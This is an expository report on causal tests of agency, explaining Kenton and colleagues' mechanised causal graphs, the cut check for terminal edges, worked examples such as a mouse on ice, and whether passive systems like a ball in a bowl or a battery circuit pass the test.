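# Causal tests of agency and controllers shaped by selection

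## What is the question, and what are policies, causal graphs and selection?

A causal test of agency is an experiment, real or imagined, to find out whether a system pursues anything. The experimenter changes the effects of the system's actions and checks whether the system then changes how it acts. The test is based on the idea that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for acting, if its actions had different effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used causal graphs to turn this idea into a formal definition. Most of them worked at the AI company DeepMind, and their motive was safety. AI systems that pursue goals competently may be dangerous, and an analyst who misidentifies which part of a system is the agent can misjudge its incentives. But the definition is not specific to computers. Systems whose rules came from evolution or training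 are hard cases for it, because both the rule and the process that produced it could be considered the agent.

The first of four example systems is a rock that has come to rest in a water pipe and happens to be the right size to block it. The second is a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back whenever somebody pushes it up the side. The third is a small device that warms its surroundings when they are cold and stops when they are hot. Nobody designed it, and it still exists because devices with a worse rule perished. The fourth is the population this device came from, which was mixed at the start and is now almost all of one kind.

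Each of these ends up in a predictable state. The pipe stays shut, the ball settles, the device's surroundings stay at a mild temperature and the population becomes uniform. Which of them, if any, acts for the sake of that state?

Predictability alone does not settle whether a system has a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe the rock as only accidentally optimal for stopping the water. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses the example of a marble in a bowl, which returns to the same state from any direction, though nobody thinks it has a goal. Biologists have had similar trouble with evolution. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts how Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958, which let biologists speak of goal-directed behaviour in organisms without suggesting that evolution itself follows a plan. Okasha also doubts an assumption shared by much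 of that older debate, that goal-directedness is an objective property and that people know it when they see it. If that doubt is fair, an experimental test would be useful.

### Controllers and policies

A controller is a system that senses something and acts on its surroundings by a rule. Thermostats, reflexes and trained neural networks are all controllers. The rule is called the controller's policy, and it maps what the controller senses to what it does. A policy can involve chance, as in "when cold, switch on nine times out of ten."

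A policy specifies what a device would do for every reading it could receive, including those that did not occur, so a single action is not enough to identify it. If a heater is running on a cold morning, the device controlling it might run it only in the cold or might never turn it off. To tell which, an observer has to know what the device would do on a hot morning.

The running example is a device that senses either cold or hot and turns a switch on or off. Turning the switch on warms the surroundings. Policy A turns the switch on when it is cold and off when it is hot, and policy B does the reverse. The example omits the two other fixed rules, always on and always off. In each round, a device with policy A survives with probability 0.9 and a device with policy B survives with probability 0.1, because B warms the surroundings when they are already hot and not when they are cold.

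Now somebody rewires the switch so that "on" cools. The sensor and the switch work as before. Only the effect of the switch position has changed, and this swaps the survival probabilities.

| | "On" warms | "On" cools |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A: on when cold, off when hot | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Policy B: off when cold, on when hot | 0.1 | 0.9 |

### Variables, arrows and interventions

Saying precisely what "the consequence of the switch position" means requires a causal model. The model is built from variables, which can take different values, such as the position of the switch. Kenton and colleagues require a definite procedure for measuring each variable and another for setting it. A causal graph shows the variables as nodes and joins some of them with arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that setting the first to a different value can change the second while everything else in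 the graph stays fixed.

One round of the example needs only four variables: the starting temperature, the switch position, the later temperature and whether the device survives. The starting temperature has an arrow to the switch, because the device senses that temperature, and another to the later temperature, because a cold room tends to stay cold. The switch has an arrow to the later temperature, which has an arrow to survival. No arrow runs from survival back to the switch, because the switch moves first. This makes it puzzling at first how an action could happen *because of* its effect, and a causal account of agency has to address that.

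Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which differs from observing the value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* illustrates the difference with a barometer. When air pressure drops, the mercury falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. Anyone who sees the mercury fall has good reason to expect a storm, but forcing it down by hand would not bring one, because the pressure causes both events and the mercury does not affect the weather. Woodward (2007) uses this contrast to define causation. On that account, X causes Y if there is some possible intervention on X such that, were it the only intervention, Y would vary along with X.

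*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a sprinkler that is on 30 per cent of the time. When the sprinkler is on, the grass always turns green. When it is off, the grass still turns green 30 per cent of the time. The grass is therefore green in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51 per cent of cases, and the sprinkler was on in 0.3 / 0.51, or about 59 per cent, of those cases. Seeing green grass raises the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30 to about 59 per cent, but painting the grass green leaves it at 30 per cent.

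One cannot learn this from frequencies alone. The percentages would be the same if the arrow ran the other way, say because a gardener waters only grass that is already green, and does so 59 per cent of the time. Intervening to turn the sprinkler on makes green grass certain in the original story but leaves its chance at 51 per cent in the gardener's story. To tell which story is true, one has to know which way the arrow runs or do the experiment.

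The running example can lead to a mistake of this kind. Someone who only watches devices with policy A will find that the switch is on when the room is cold, and could conclude that "on" makes rooms cold. Setting the switch by hand, whatever the temperature, would correct the mistake.

A variable's mechanism is the way it depends on the variables with arrows into it. For the grass, the mechanism is the pair of probabilities just given, one for each state of the sprinkler. For an action, it is the policy. An intervention that fixes the sprinkler at "on" replaces the sprinkler's mechanism but leaves the grass's mechanism unchanged, which is why we can calculate the intervention's effect.

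If a system may be an agent, the timing of an intervention also matters. Hammond and colleagues give the sprinkler an owner, Mr Jones, who wants green grass. He can choose a different watering policy if he is told beforehand that somebody will change the grass, but not if the change comes after he has chosen. A mechanism intervention is a lasting change to how a variable depends on its causes, made so that a policy has the chance to adjust to it. An object-level intervention changes a variable's value in one episode, after policies are settled. In the running example, holding the switch at "on" for a single round is an object-level intervention, while rewiring it permanently is a mechanism intervention. For systems that learn, Kenton and colleagues suggest applying the lasting change in every episode and looking at behaviour only after learning has finished. The experiment then tests whether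 the policy adjusts.

### Selection, with and without copying

Selection needs two things: variants that differ, and differences that affect how long the variants last. Start the running example with 1,000 devices of each policy and leave the switch wired so that "on" warms. After one round one expects 900 devices with policy A and 100 with policy B. After two rounds the numbers are 810 and 10, and after three they are 729 and 1. With equal numbers at the start, the share of A after *n* rounds is

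0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ),

which gives 90 per cent, then 98.8, then 99.9. No device has changed its policy along the way. The population has changed a great deal.

That calculation does not involve reproduction. Standard accounts of natural selection add that survivors have offspring that resemble their parents. Suppose that after every round the surviving devices make exact copies of themselves until there are 2,000 again, with each policy copied in proportion to its number of survivors. The shares of A and B are the same as before, but the total number of devices differs. With copying, three rounds leave about 1,997 devices with policy A and 3 with policy B. Without copying, 730 devices remain, and the total can only fall further.

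In survival-only selection, variants persist or vanish but leave no copies. Whether this counts as selection in the biologist's sense is disputed. The best-known dispute concerns Gaia, the hypothesis that life keeps the Earth fit for life. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes Dawkins and Gould's objection that there is no population, because there is only one Earth, and no reproduction, because the Earth has no daughter planets. In one reply, Doolittle and Inkpen drop the requirement for reproduction and require only that the same pattern persist over time.

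Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, show how this could work. In their simulation, microbes convert a nutrient from one chemical form to another, and two overlapping chains of reactions can each recycle it. One chain also gives off a by-product that slowly depletes a chemical reservoir. When the reservoir runs out, the climate shifts abruptly and suppresses a species that the other chain depends on, so that chain disappears. The chains themselves do not reproduce, although the microbes do. The first chain outlasts the second because of its effect on the environment, and selection among the microbes never favours its genes over those of the second.

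The result is fragile, since the takeover happened when the climate ran ten times slower than the biology but not when it ran twenty times slower, with all other settings equal. The takeover also did not improve the planet, since the average nutrient level fell. Boyle and colleagues claim only that this kind of selection is theoretically coherent, and their chains of reactions are not controllers in the sense used above. Still, the model makes it hard to dismiss survival-only selection as wordplay.

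A selecting process is any process that determines which controllers exist based on the controllers' effects. Natural selection, survival-only selection, and design by trial and error are all selecting processes. So is the training of a neural network, which keeps or discards changes to the network according to how well its outputs score.

### Adapting to consequences

Kenton and colleagues introduce their definition with the example of a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably charge a different price, because its choice depends on how the price affects profit. A firm that didn't know about the change would keep its price the same, even if it cared about profit. The definition therefore needs interventions that last long enough for a policy to respond to them.

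Kenton and colleagues accept that their causal definition can be read as an elaboration of either of two older views. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls a system intentional if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The causal definition depends instead on what the system would do if its actions had other effects. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), link purpose to behaviour steered by its remaining distance from a goal. Under the causal definition, the steering rule itself must change if the actions would have different effects.

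*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its definition of "functional agency" in AI systems on this idea. It also requires that the system be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes, a requirement Kenton and colleagues do not state in their informal version. Neither the device nor the population in the running example obviously does that.

If somebody permanently rewires the switch, policy could change in two ways. An individual device might start following a different rule during its lifetime, or the mix of rules in the population might shift over the rounds while every device keeps its original rule. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who belong to the Causal Incentives Working Group along with Hammond and several of the others, treat both changes as adaptation and suggest measuring how fast each one happens. In their example, a person who notices the cold puts on a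 coat, and a species may evolve warmer fur.

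## How does the causal test decide that something is an agent?

A policy can change for reasons unrelated to the effects of action. If somebody damages the heating device's sensor while rewiring its switch, the device will follow a new rule, but it has not adapted to anything. To distinguish such changes from adaptation, Kenton and colleagues specify a series of interventions, some of which disconnect an action from its effects. They record the results in a graph and use it to identify which variables are decisions and what those decisions are for.

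### Mechanisms as variables

The graph is based on a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it and a random term. In the running example, the later temperature would be a function of the starting temperature, the switch position and chance. A mechanised structural causal model also gives each of these variables a mechanism variable, whose value specifies the function. Policy A and policy B are two possible values of the switch position's mechanism variable.

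Each mechanism variable has an arrow to the ordinary variable it governs. Arrows between ordinary variables can't form loops, but Kenton and colleagues allow loops between mechanism variables. For example, two competing firms may each choose a pricing policy in response to the other's.

Arrows between mechanisms are unusual, because much work on causality assumes that changing one mechanism leaves all the others unchanged. In the classic example, some countries have more high ground than others, but the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in all of them. A policy is an exception if it depends on how the rest of the world works, and the test checks for such exceptions.

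Kenton and colleagues adapted these graphs from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, the analyst first labels which variables are decisions and which are utilities, the quantities that agents try to maximize. Kenton and colleagues leave out the labels and try to recover them by experiment.

The distinction between mechanism and object-level interventions also comes from Hammond and colleagues, who describe them as interventions made before and after agents choose their policies. They illustrate it with a job market. Half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and the firm's hiring system has data only on whether an applicant went to university. A job is worth 5 to a worker, while university costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses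 1 from rejecting a hard-working one.

In one equilibrium of this game, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The firm's rule might also be to reject all graduates, which doesn't affect its payoff because there are none. Suppose somebody then forces every worker to attend. If the firm has already settled on its rule, the workers get no jobs and their expected payoff is −1.5, the average loss from studying. If the firm learns that attendance is forced before it chooses a rule, it can work out that a degree no longer tells it anything about a worker. It then hires everyone, because that earns it 0.5 per applicant, compared with −0.5 for hiring no one. The workers' expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

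Hammond and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents know when they choose their policies, not to the order of moves in the game. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the scheme to interventions that only some of the agents know about.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their test with the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

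The ordinary variables form a chain from choice to position to utility. The cheese's location is part of the mechanism that relates position to utility, so the cheese has no node of its own. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism that relates choice to position. The mouse senses nothing before it chooses, so its policy is a rule such as "always go right".

A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

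*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30. In general, the advantage of going right over going left is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 here. This advantage changes sign if only one of *p* and *q* crosses one half.

If the experimenter permanently moves the cheese, so that *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, right succeeds with probability 0.30 and left with 0.70. A mouse that has the chance to learn this will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays in place but the ice becomes so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. The policy therefore responds to both mechanisms, so the graph has an arrow from each mechanism to the policy.

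### Ends, means and the cut check

The mouse has different reasons for these two responses. It is after the cheese, and the ice matters to it only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two responses with a structural mechanism intervention, a lasting change that makes a variable independent of its ordinary causes. For example, the experimenter could carry the mouse to the right-hand square 75 per cent of the time and to the left-hand one 25 per cent of the time, whatever it chose. To remove all of a variable's effects, the experimenter intervenes in this way on every variable its arrows point to.

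With these interventions they define a terminal edge. Take an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. It is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism under at least one intervention that removes W's effects.
- V's mechanism does not respond to W's mechanism under any intervention that removes V's effects.

The first condition separates ends from means. The second is the cut check, which a policy passes if it stops responding once its actions no longer affect anything downstream. For the mouse, the relevant chances of getting the cheese are these:

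| Lasting change | Going right | Going left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese moved (*q* = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| More slippery ice (*p* = 0.25) | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.70 |
| Position independent of choice | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Position independent of choice, cheese moved | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheese handed out by coin toss, whatever the position | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy is terminal. Utility has no effects in this graph, so the first condition requires removing nothing, and the policy responds to the cheese mechanism. For the cut check, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. Moving the cheese still lowers the mouse's chances from 0.70 to 0.30, but by the same amount for either choice, so the mouse has no reason to switch.

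The arrow from the ice mechanism to the policy fails the first condition because the mouse values its position only as a means of getting cheese. Once a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, its position no longer matters to it, and it stops adapting to the ice.

The informal wording of the cut check in *Discovering Agents* is easy to read backwards, as Roman Leventov pointed out in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong. An agent's policy has to *stop* responding when its actions lose their effects. The device with the damaged sensor fails because the rewiring still changes its policy even when its switch is disconnected from the heater.

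A less artificial case is a recommender system that tries to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If its designers fitted the model to past data, a lasting change in how users react to recommendations will also change how the model predicts clicks. The graph therefore has an arrow between the two mechanisms. But the predicted clicks have no effects in the graph for this response to depend on, so the arrow is not terminal. For the same reason, a variable with no effects in the graph can never count as a decision.

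### From experiments to a verdict

Algorithm 1 turns the experiments into a graph. The experimenter tests for an arrow from one variable to another by fixing all the other variables, including the mechanisms, then varying the first and watching the second. If the second responds under at least one setting of the rest, the algorithm adds the arrow. The experimenter has to try many settings because a dependence may appear only in some of them. For example, if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so an experimenter who tried only *q* = 0.5 would miss that arrow. Once all the arrows are in place, the algorithm checks each arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions and marks the terminal ones.

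Holding everything else fixed also separates direct from indirect responses. Kenton and colleagues show this with an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward of each available action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. In their model, the actor maximises the predicted reward and the critic minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual reward. If actions start to have different effects on the surroundings, both policies will change after retraining. But if the experimenter holds the critic's policy fixed, the actor's policy stays the same because the predictions it receives haven't changed. The arrow from the surroundings therefore goes only to the critic's policy.

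Algorithm 2 then assigns the labels. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has a terminal edge coming in, and a utility if its mechanism has a terminal edge going out. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through others, belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the choice is the only decision and getting the cheese is the only utility. Given this choice of variables, the algorithm finds two agents in the actor-critic system, the actor and the critic. A chain of causes in which no mechanism responds to another contains no agents.

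Nobody expects to run the whole procedure on an arbitrary physical system. Tom Everitt, one of the authors, said in the LessWrong discussion that the procedure is valuable mainly because one could run the experiment in principle, which gives arguments about agents something definite to refer to.

### Policies that adjust over many episodes

A commenter in the same discussion objected that the test works only after someone has sorted the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, and that a physical system does not come with its variables already sorted. Everitt replied that Appendix B of the paper shows how the sorting arises from repetition. Its example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward after each pick.

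Over two rounds, the program's policy in round two depends on its pick and reward in round one. The reward mechanism (the way rewards work) therefore influences the round-one reward, which influences the round-two policy, in an ordinary causal chain that runs forward in time. Kenton and colleagues simplify this graph in two steps. They first leave out the round-one pick and reward, which shortens the chain to a single arrow from the round-one reward mechanism to the round-two policy. They then merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. Intervening on a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds, while measuring it means looking at round two. The result is a terminal arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy.

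The arrow from the consequence to the choice stands for a sequence in which the consequences of earlier actions shape later actions. The arrow therefore only appears to run backwards, and no action has to happen because of its own effect.

In a repeated version of the mouse example, the mouse tries each direction 100 times and then always takes the one where it found cheese more often. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.70 and on the left with probability 0.30, the mouse can expect to find it about 70 times on the right and 30 times on the left, so it settles on right. If the experimenter swaps these probabilities from the first episode onward, which is a mechanism intervention, the mouse settles on left. If the experimenter swaps them only in episode 500, which is an object-level intervention, the mouse still goes right and finds the cheese with probability 0.30. The mouse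 also keeps going right if the swap is permanent but starts in episode 500, because it stopped learning after episode 200. A lasting change therefore affects the policy only if it begins while the mouse is still learning. Measuring the settled policy exactly would take infinitely many episodes.

Leventov objected that this scheme assumes policies stay fixed within an episode. People can revise a policy after a single event, and others who know this will take it into account. In a graph, such a revision would be an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. The definition of a mechanised model does not allow such arrows, and Algorithm 1 stops with an error if it finds one. The objection does not affect the mouse or the bandit program, which learn only between episodes, but it limits the test to systems whose acting can be separated from their learning. Choosing shorter episodes might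 avoid the problem.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that the two algorithms recover the correct graph of decisions, utilities and agents. The proof needs five assumptions about the system, and the abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, accordingly limits the claim to a given set of variables and certain assumptions. In plain words, they are:

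1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, causal paths from its decisions to its utilities tie these together, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Every agent plays a best response. Whatever lasting changes the experimenter makes, its policy maximises its expected utility in every situation it may face.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies without a reason.
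4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges coming in.
5. For every variable, the experimenter can install any deterministic rule that relates it to its causes.

The proof considers a real decision with two options, 0 and 1, and a utility that the decision can affect. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter make every variable on the path between them copy the one before, so that the utility equals the decision. By assumption 2, the agent then chooses 1. The experimenter now reverses the last step, so that 0 gives the higher utility, and the agent switches to 0. This switch establishes an edge from the utility's mechanism to the policy. If the experimenter then cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies are equally good, and by assumption 3 the agent stays with the one it ranks first. The edge therefore passes the cut check, and the algorithms label the decision correctly.

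The test never labels a variable as a utility if it isn't one. Once the experimenter has removed such a variable's effects, changing its mechanism doesn't change anyone's expected utility, so an agent that plays best responses and breaks ties consistently will not react. The test also never labels a variable as a decision if it isn't one, but that is because assumption 4 directly excludes the possibility.

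Kenton and colleagues consider assumption 1 the most restrictive and the others more benign. They give two examples in which it fails. The first is an assistance game, in which a robot and a human have the same utility but the robot has to infer the human's preferences. The algorithms merge the two into a single agent. In the second, an agent can influence its own utility only through the way another agent's policy responds to its own. The algorithms fail to detect the first agent and label its decision a chance variable.

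If some of the assumptions fail, Algorithm 2 will still find a decision when three conditions hold. The graph must include the decision's utility or a variable on the path to it, that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must have lasting interventions that change the best policy and that the agent can respond to. But the algorithm may also label variables as decisions when they are not.

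### Responding and responding optimally

The algorithms check whether a policy changes and under which interventions it stops changing. They never calculate an expected utility. The theorem assumes that the change is an improvement, but a policy can change without improving.

A mouse might always head for the side where the cheese is less likely to be, but ignore the cheese when its choice has no effect. Its graph would be the same as the ordinary mouse's, including the terminal edge. This is not much of a problem, since we can describe the mouse as optimally avoiding cheese. The algorithms identify the variable that a policy is about, but not whether the agent wants more or less of it.

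A clearer case is a sluggish mouse that goes left only if the cheese is on the left more than 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes right, including when its choice makes no difference. When the cheese is on the left 70 per cent of the time, the mouse goes right and succeeds with probability 0.40, although going left would give it 0.60. This is not a best response, so the theorem does not cover the mouse. The algorithms still label its choice a decision, because its policy changes when *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and stops changing under the cut.

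The algorithms can also make the opposite error and miss an agent. Suppose a mouse goes right as long as this gets it the cheese at least half the time, and otherwise goes left. In the original set-up the chances of success on the two sides add up to one, so this rule picks the best direction for every combination of *p* and *q*. The experimenter then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, as in the table. When the cheese is mostly on the right, a mouse that chooses right gets it 70 per cent of the time, so it keeps choosing right. After the cheese has moved, choosing right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so the mouse switches to left, although this does not help. Its policy still responds when its actions have no effect, so it fails the cut check and the algorithms do not count it as an agent. The mouse violates assumption 3, because it switches between equally good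 policies. The error also depends on which cut the experimenter tries. If a fair coin decided the mouse's position, choosing right would succeed half the time wherever the cheese was, and the policy would not respond. This is why the definition requires the response to disappear under every such cut.

Many animals and learning programs settle for what is good enough, so assumptions 2 and 3 matter in practice. The framework of Hammond and colleagues is more permissive. It describes how an agent chooses its policy with a rationality relation, which lists the policies the agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. Best response is one such relation, but others can describe agents that accept any policy close enough to the best, or even agents that act at random.

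*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds this freedom into its definition of an agent. It defines something as an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if its policy fits that relation whatever the other mechanisms are. Under this definition everything is an agent for some utility function, including the rock in the pipe, because every policy is a best response if all outcomes are worth the same. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but not the device whose sensor breaks during the rewiring, since that device's policy does change, and any change is optimal if all outcomes are worth the same. Excluding the device requires either restricting the utility function or using something like the cut check.

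## Can a passive stable system pass the test?

A passive stable system settles into a state, or returns to it, through its ordinary dynamics. Few people would call such a system an agent, so the causal test should reject it. The rock in the pipe is easy to reject, but the ball in the bowl is not, and an electrical circuit helps explain why.

### The rock

The rock's size affects how much water flows past it, and the pipe's width is part of the mechanism that relates size to flow. Kenton and colleagues don't count the rock as an agent because, if somebody permanently widened the pipe, the rock would stay the same size and the water would run round it. The graph has no arrow from the flow's mechanism to the size's mechanism, so there is nothing for the cut check to examine.

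The case would be different if many stones had washed down the pipe and only one that fitted had stuck. A wider pipe would then have caught a bigger stone, but through a kind of selection rather than passive stability.

### The ball and the cut check

Unlike the rock, the ball settles in a different place when its surroundings change. If somebody reshapes the bowl to move its lowest point 5 centimetres to the right, the ball settles 5 centimetres further right. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on how the policy is defined.

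The obvious candidate for a policy is the ball's law of motion, which relates a slope to a movement much as a controller's policy relates a reading to an action. The ball accelerates downhill, more strongly on steeper slopes, and friction slows it. This law is the same in both bowls, but the ball meets different slopes, just as a heating device with policy A switches on more often in a cold winter without changing its policy.

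An analyst could instead treat the ball's resting place as the policy, since that does respond to the bowl's shape. Suppose the ball's weight closes a switch at the centre of the original bowl, the switch lights a lamp, and nothing else is downstream of the ball. For the cut check, the experimenter wires the lamp to stay on wherever the ball is, and then reshapes the bowl. The ball still rolls to the new lowest point, although its position no longer affects anything in the graph. The ball therefore fails the cut check, like the device whose sensor broke during the rewiring.

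### A battery and its load

Some passive systems seem to stop responding when the experimenter cuts off their effects. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss circuits, so the following case is this report's derivation from their definitions.

A battery supplies 10 volts and has an internal resistance of 1 ohm. It drives a current *I* through a load, such as a heating coil, with resistance *R*. Each ampere uses up 1 volt inside the battery, which leaves 10 − *I* volts for the load. Ohm's law says that the load's voltage is also *R* × *I*. The current therefore settles at

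*I* = 10 / (1 + *R*),

which is 5 amperes for a 1-ohm load and 2 amperes for a 4-ohm load.

The two ordinary variables are the current and the load's voltage, with an arrow from current to voltage. The load's resistance is the voltage's mechanism, because it determines how much voltage a given current produces. The current has no causes in this graph, so its mechanism is the value at which it settles. Swapping the loads changes that value, so the graph has an arrow from the voltage's mechanism to the current's mechanism. The voltage has no effects in the graph, so this arrow meets the first condition for a terminal edge.

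For the cut check, the experimenter has to make the voltage independent of the battery's current. A regulated power supply connected across the load can do this by holding the voltage fixed.

| Lasting change | Battery current | Load voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 1-ohm load | 5 A | 5 V |
| 4-ohm load | 2 A | 8 V |
| Voltage clamped at 5 V, either load | 5 A | 5 V |
| Voltage clamped at 8 V, either load | 2 A | 8 V |

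With the voltage clamped at 5 volts, the battery's current is 5 amperes whichever load is connected. The current seems to respond to the load only when the current affects the load's voltage. If that is the right comparison, the arrow is terminal, and the algorithms will label the current a decision and the voltage its utility.

But swapping the loads is the wrong comparison, because under the clamp it doesn't change the voltage's mechanism. The value of the mechanism variable is the rule that gives the voltage for each current, and under the clamp that rule is "5 volts, whatever the current" for both loads. The experimenter can still change the mechanism by clamping the voltage at a different level. Raising the level from 5 to 8 volts lowers the current from 5 to 2 amperes, so the current responds even after the cut and the arrow is not terminal. A real agent would pass here, because it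 would have no reason to change its policy if its utility were fixed at 8 instead of 5.

The published pseudocode for Algorithm 1 sets the same mechanism variable twice when the supposed utility is a direct effect of the supposed decision, once to make the cut and once to vary the mechanism. If a program kept the first setting, it would never detect a response and would wrongly label the current a decision.

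That label would be wrong even as a description of behaviour, because the circuit does not maximise voltage. With the 1-ohm load, the current settles at 5 amperes, which gives 5 volts, although the battery's short-circuit current of 10 amperes would give 10 volts. No other preference over voltages fits the circuit's behaviour either. Suppose an agent could choose any current between 0 and 10 amperes and cared only about the voltage. If it chose 5 amperes with the 1-ohm load, no voltage up to 10 volts could be better than 5. To match the circuit with a 3-ohm load, it would have to choose 7.5 volts when 5 volts was available, so 7.5 would have to be as good as 5. By the same reasoning, all the voltages at which the circuit can settle would have to be equally good. An agent that breaks ties in a fixed order would then stay at 5 amperes if the 1-ohm load were replaced with a 1.5-ohm one, whereas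 the circuit's current drops to 4 amperes.

### A second look at the ball

The circuit fails because its current depends on the level of the voltage, whereas an agent's policy depends only on differences between the outcomes of its options. A passive system that responded only to differences might therefore pass. A ball on a slope is such a system, because it responds to the slope, which is a difference in height between neighbouring places.

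Suppose the graph contains the ball's resting place and, instead of the lamp, the ball's height above the table. The resting place affects the height, and the shape of the bowl is the height's mechanism because it determines how high the ball is at each position. Somebody always releases the ball at the centre, and friction brings it to rest.

| Lasting change | Where the ball comes to rest |
|---|---|
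| Bowl lowest 5 cm left of centre | 5 cm left |
| Bowl lowest 5 cm right of centre | 5 cm right |
| Level floor at table height | At the centre |
| Level floor 10 cm above the table | At the centre |

The first two rows show an arrow from the height's mechanism to the resting place's mechanism. The height has no effects in the graph, so the arrow meets the first condition. To make the height independent of the position, the experimenter must replace the bowl with a level floor. On a level floor the ball stays where it is released, however high the floor is, so the arrow passes the cut check. The algorithms therefore label the resting place a decision and the height its utility.

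The ball failed earlier because its height was missing from the graph. The bowl's shape was part of the background, so the experimenter could still change it after cutting the ball off from the lamp. With height in the graph, the shape is the link between the ball and its effect, so the cut flattens the bowl. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that two plausible choices of variables can make this test give opposite results for the same system, and the ball seems to be an example.

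The ball's height and position meet the modelling advice of Kenton and colleagues, who want variables that someone can set separately and whose values never exclude one another. Somebody can lift the ball without moving it sideways, or move it sideways and let the bowl determine its height. This is a reply to the objection that height is just another aspect of where the ball is, not an effect of its position.

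Another objection is that the ball does not minimise its height. If the bowl has a shallow dip near the centre and a deeper one further away, the ball rolls into the shallow dip and stays there. Staying there is not a best response, so the theorem does not cover the ball, but the algorithms still find the terminal edge, as they did for the sluggish mouse. Requiring best responses would also exclude many animals and learning programs, because they get stuck on solutions that are only locally good.

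The problem probably extends well beyond balls. A hanging chain settles into the shape with the lowest possible centre of mass, and a soap film settles into a shape whose area no small change could reduce. With suitable variables, either could receive a terminal edge in the same way.

### Feedback and the ban on cycles

In the circuit, the current affects the voltage through the load, and the voltage affects the current through the battery, so a natural graph would have arrows both ways. But loops between ordinary variables aren't allowed. If an analyst keeps only the arrow from current to voltage, the battery's half of the loop becomes an arrow between mechanisms.

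Causal models of systems at equilibrium avoid this. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, derive such models from the equations that govern how a system changes over time. They set every rate of change to zero and label each resulting equation with the variable whose rate of change it originally gave. To model an intervention that holds a variable at some value, they replace the equation labelled with that variable by one that sets it to that value, and leave the rest unchanged. Without the labels, it would be unclear which equation to replace.

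They illustrate the method with masses joined by springs between two walls. With two masses, three identical springs and walls 30 centimetres apart, each mass settles halfway between its neighbours, at 10 and 20 centimetres from the left wall. If somebody holds the second mass at 26 centimetres, the first settles at 13. If they hold only the first mass, at 4 centimetres, the second settles at 17. Each position therefore affects the other. This loop has a clear meaning because the variables stand for settled positions, not measurements at one moment.

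The same treatment of the circuit gives the equation *I* = 10 − *V* for the current, where *V* is the load's voltage, and *V* = *R* × *I* for the voltage. Swapping the load changes only the second equation. Clamping the voltage replaces the second equation, and the first then gives the current. Neither mechanism responds to the other, so nothing in this model could count as a decision.

Even without loops, an analyst can describe more than the circuit's settled current by giving the current and voltage separate nodes at each moment. Suppose the circuit contains a coil that slows changes in the current, so that at each step the current moves a tenth of the way towards 10 − *V*. Starting from zero, the current with the 1-ohm load is 1, then 1.8, then 2.44 amperes, and it approaches 5. With the 4-ohm load it is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2. The rule for the next current is the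 same in both cases. All the arrows run forward in time, and no mechanism responds to another.

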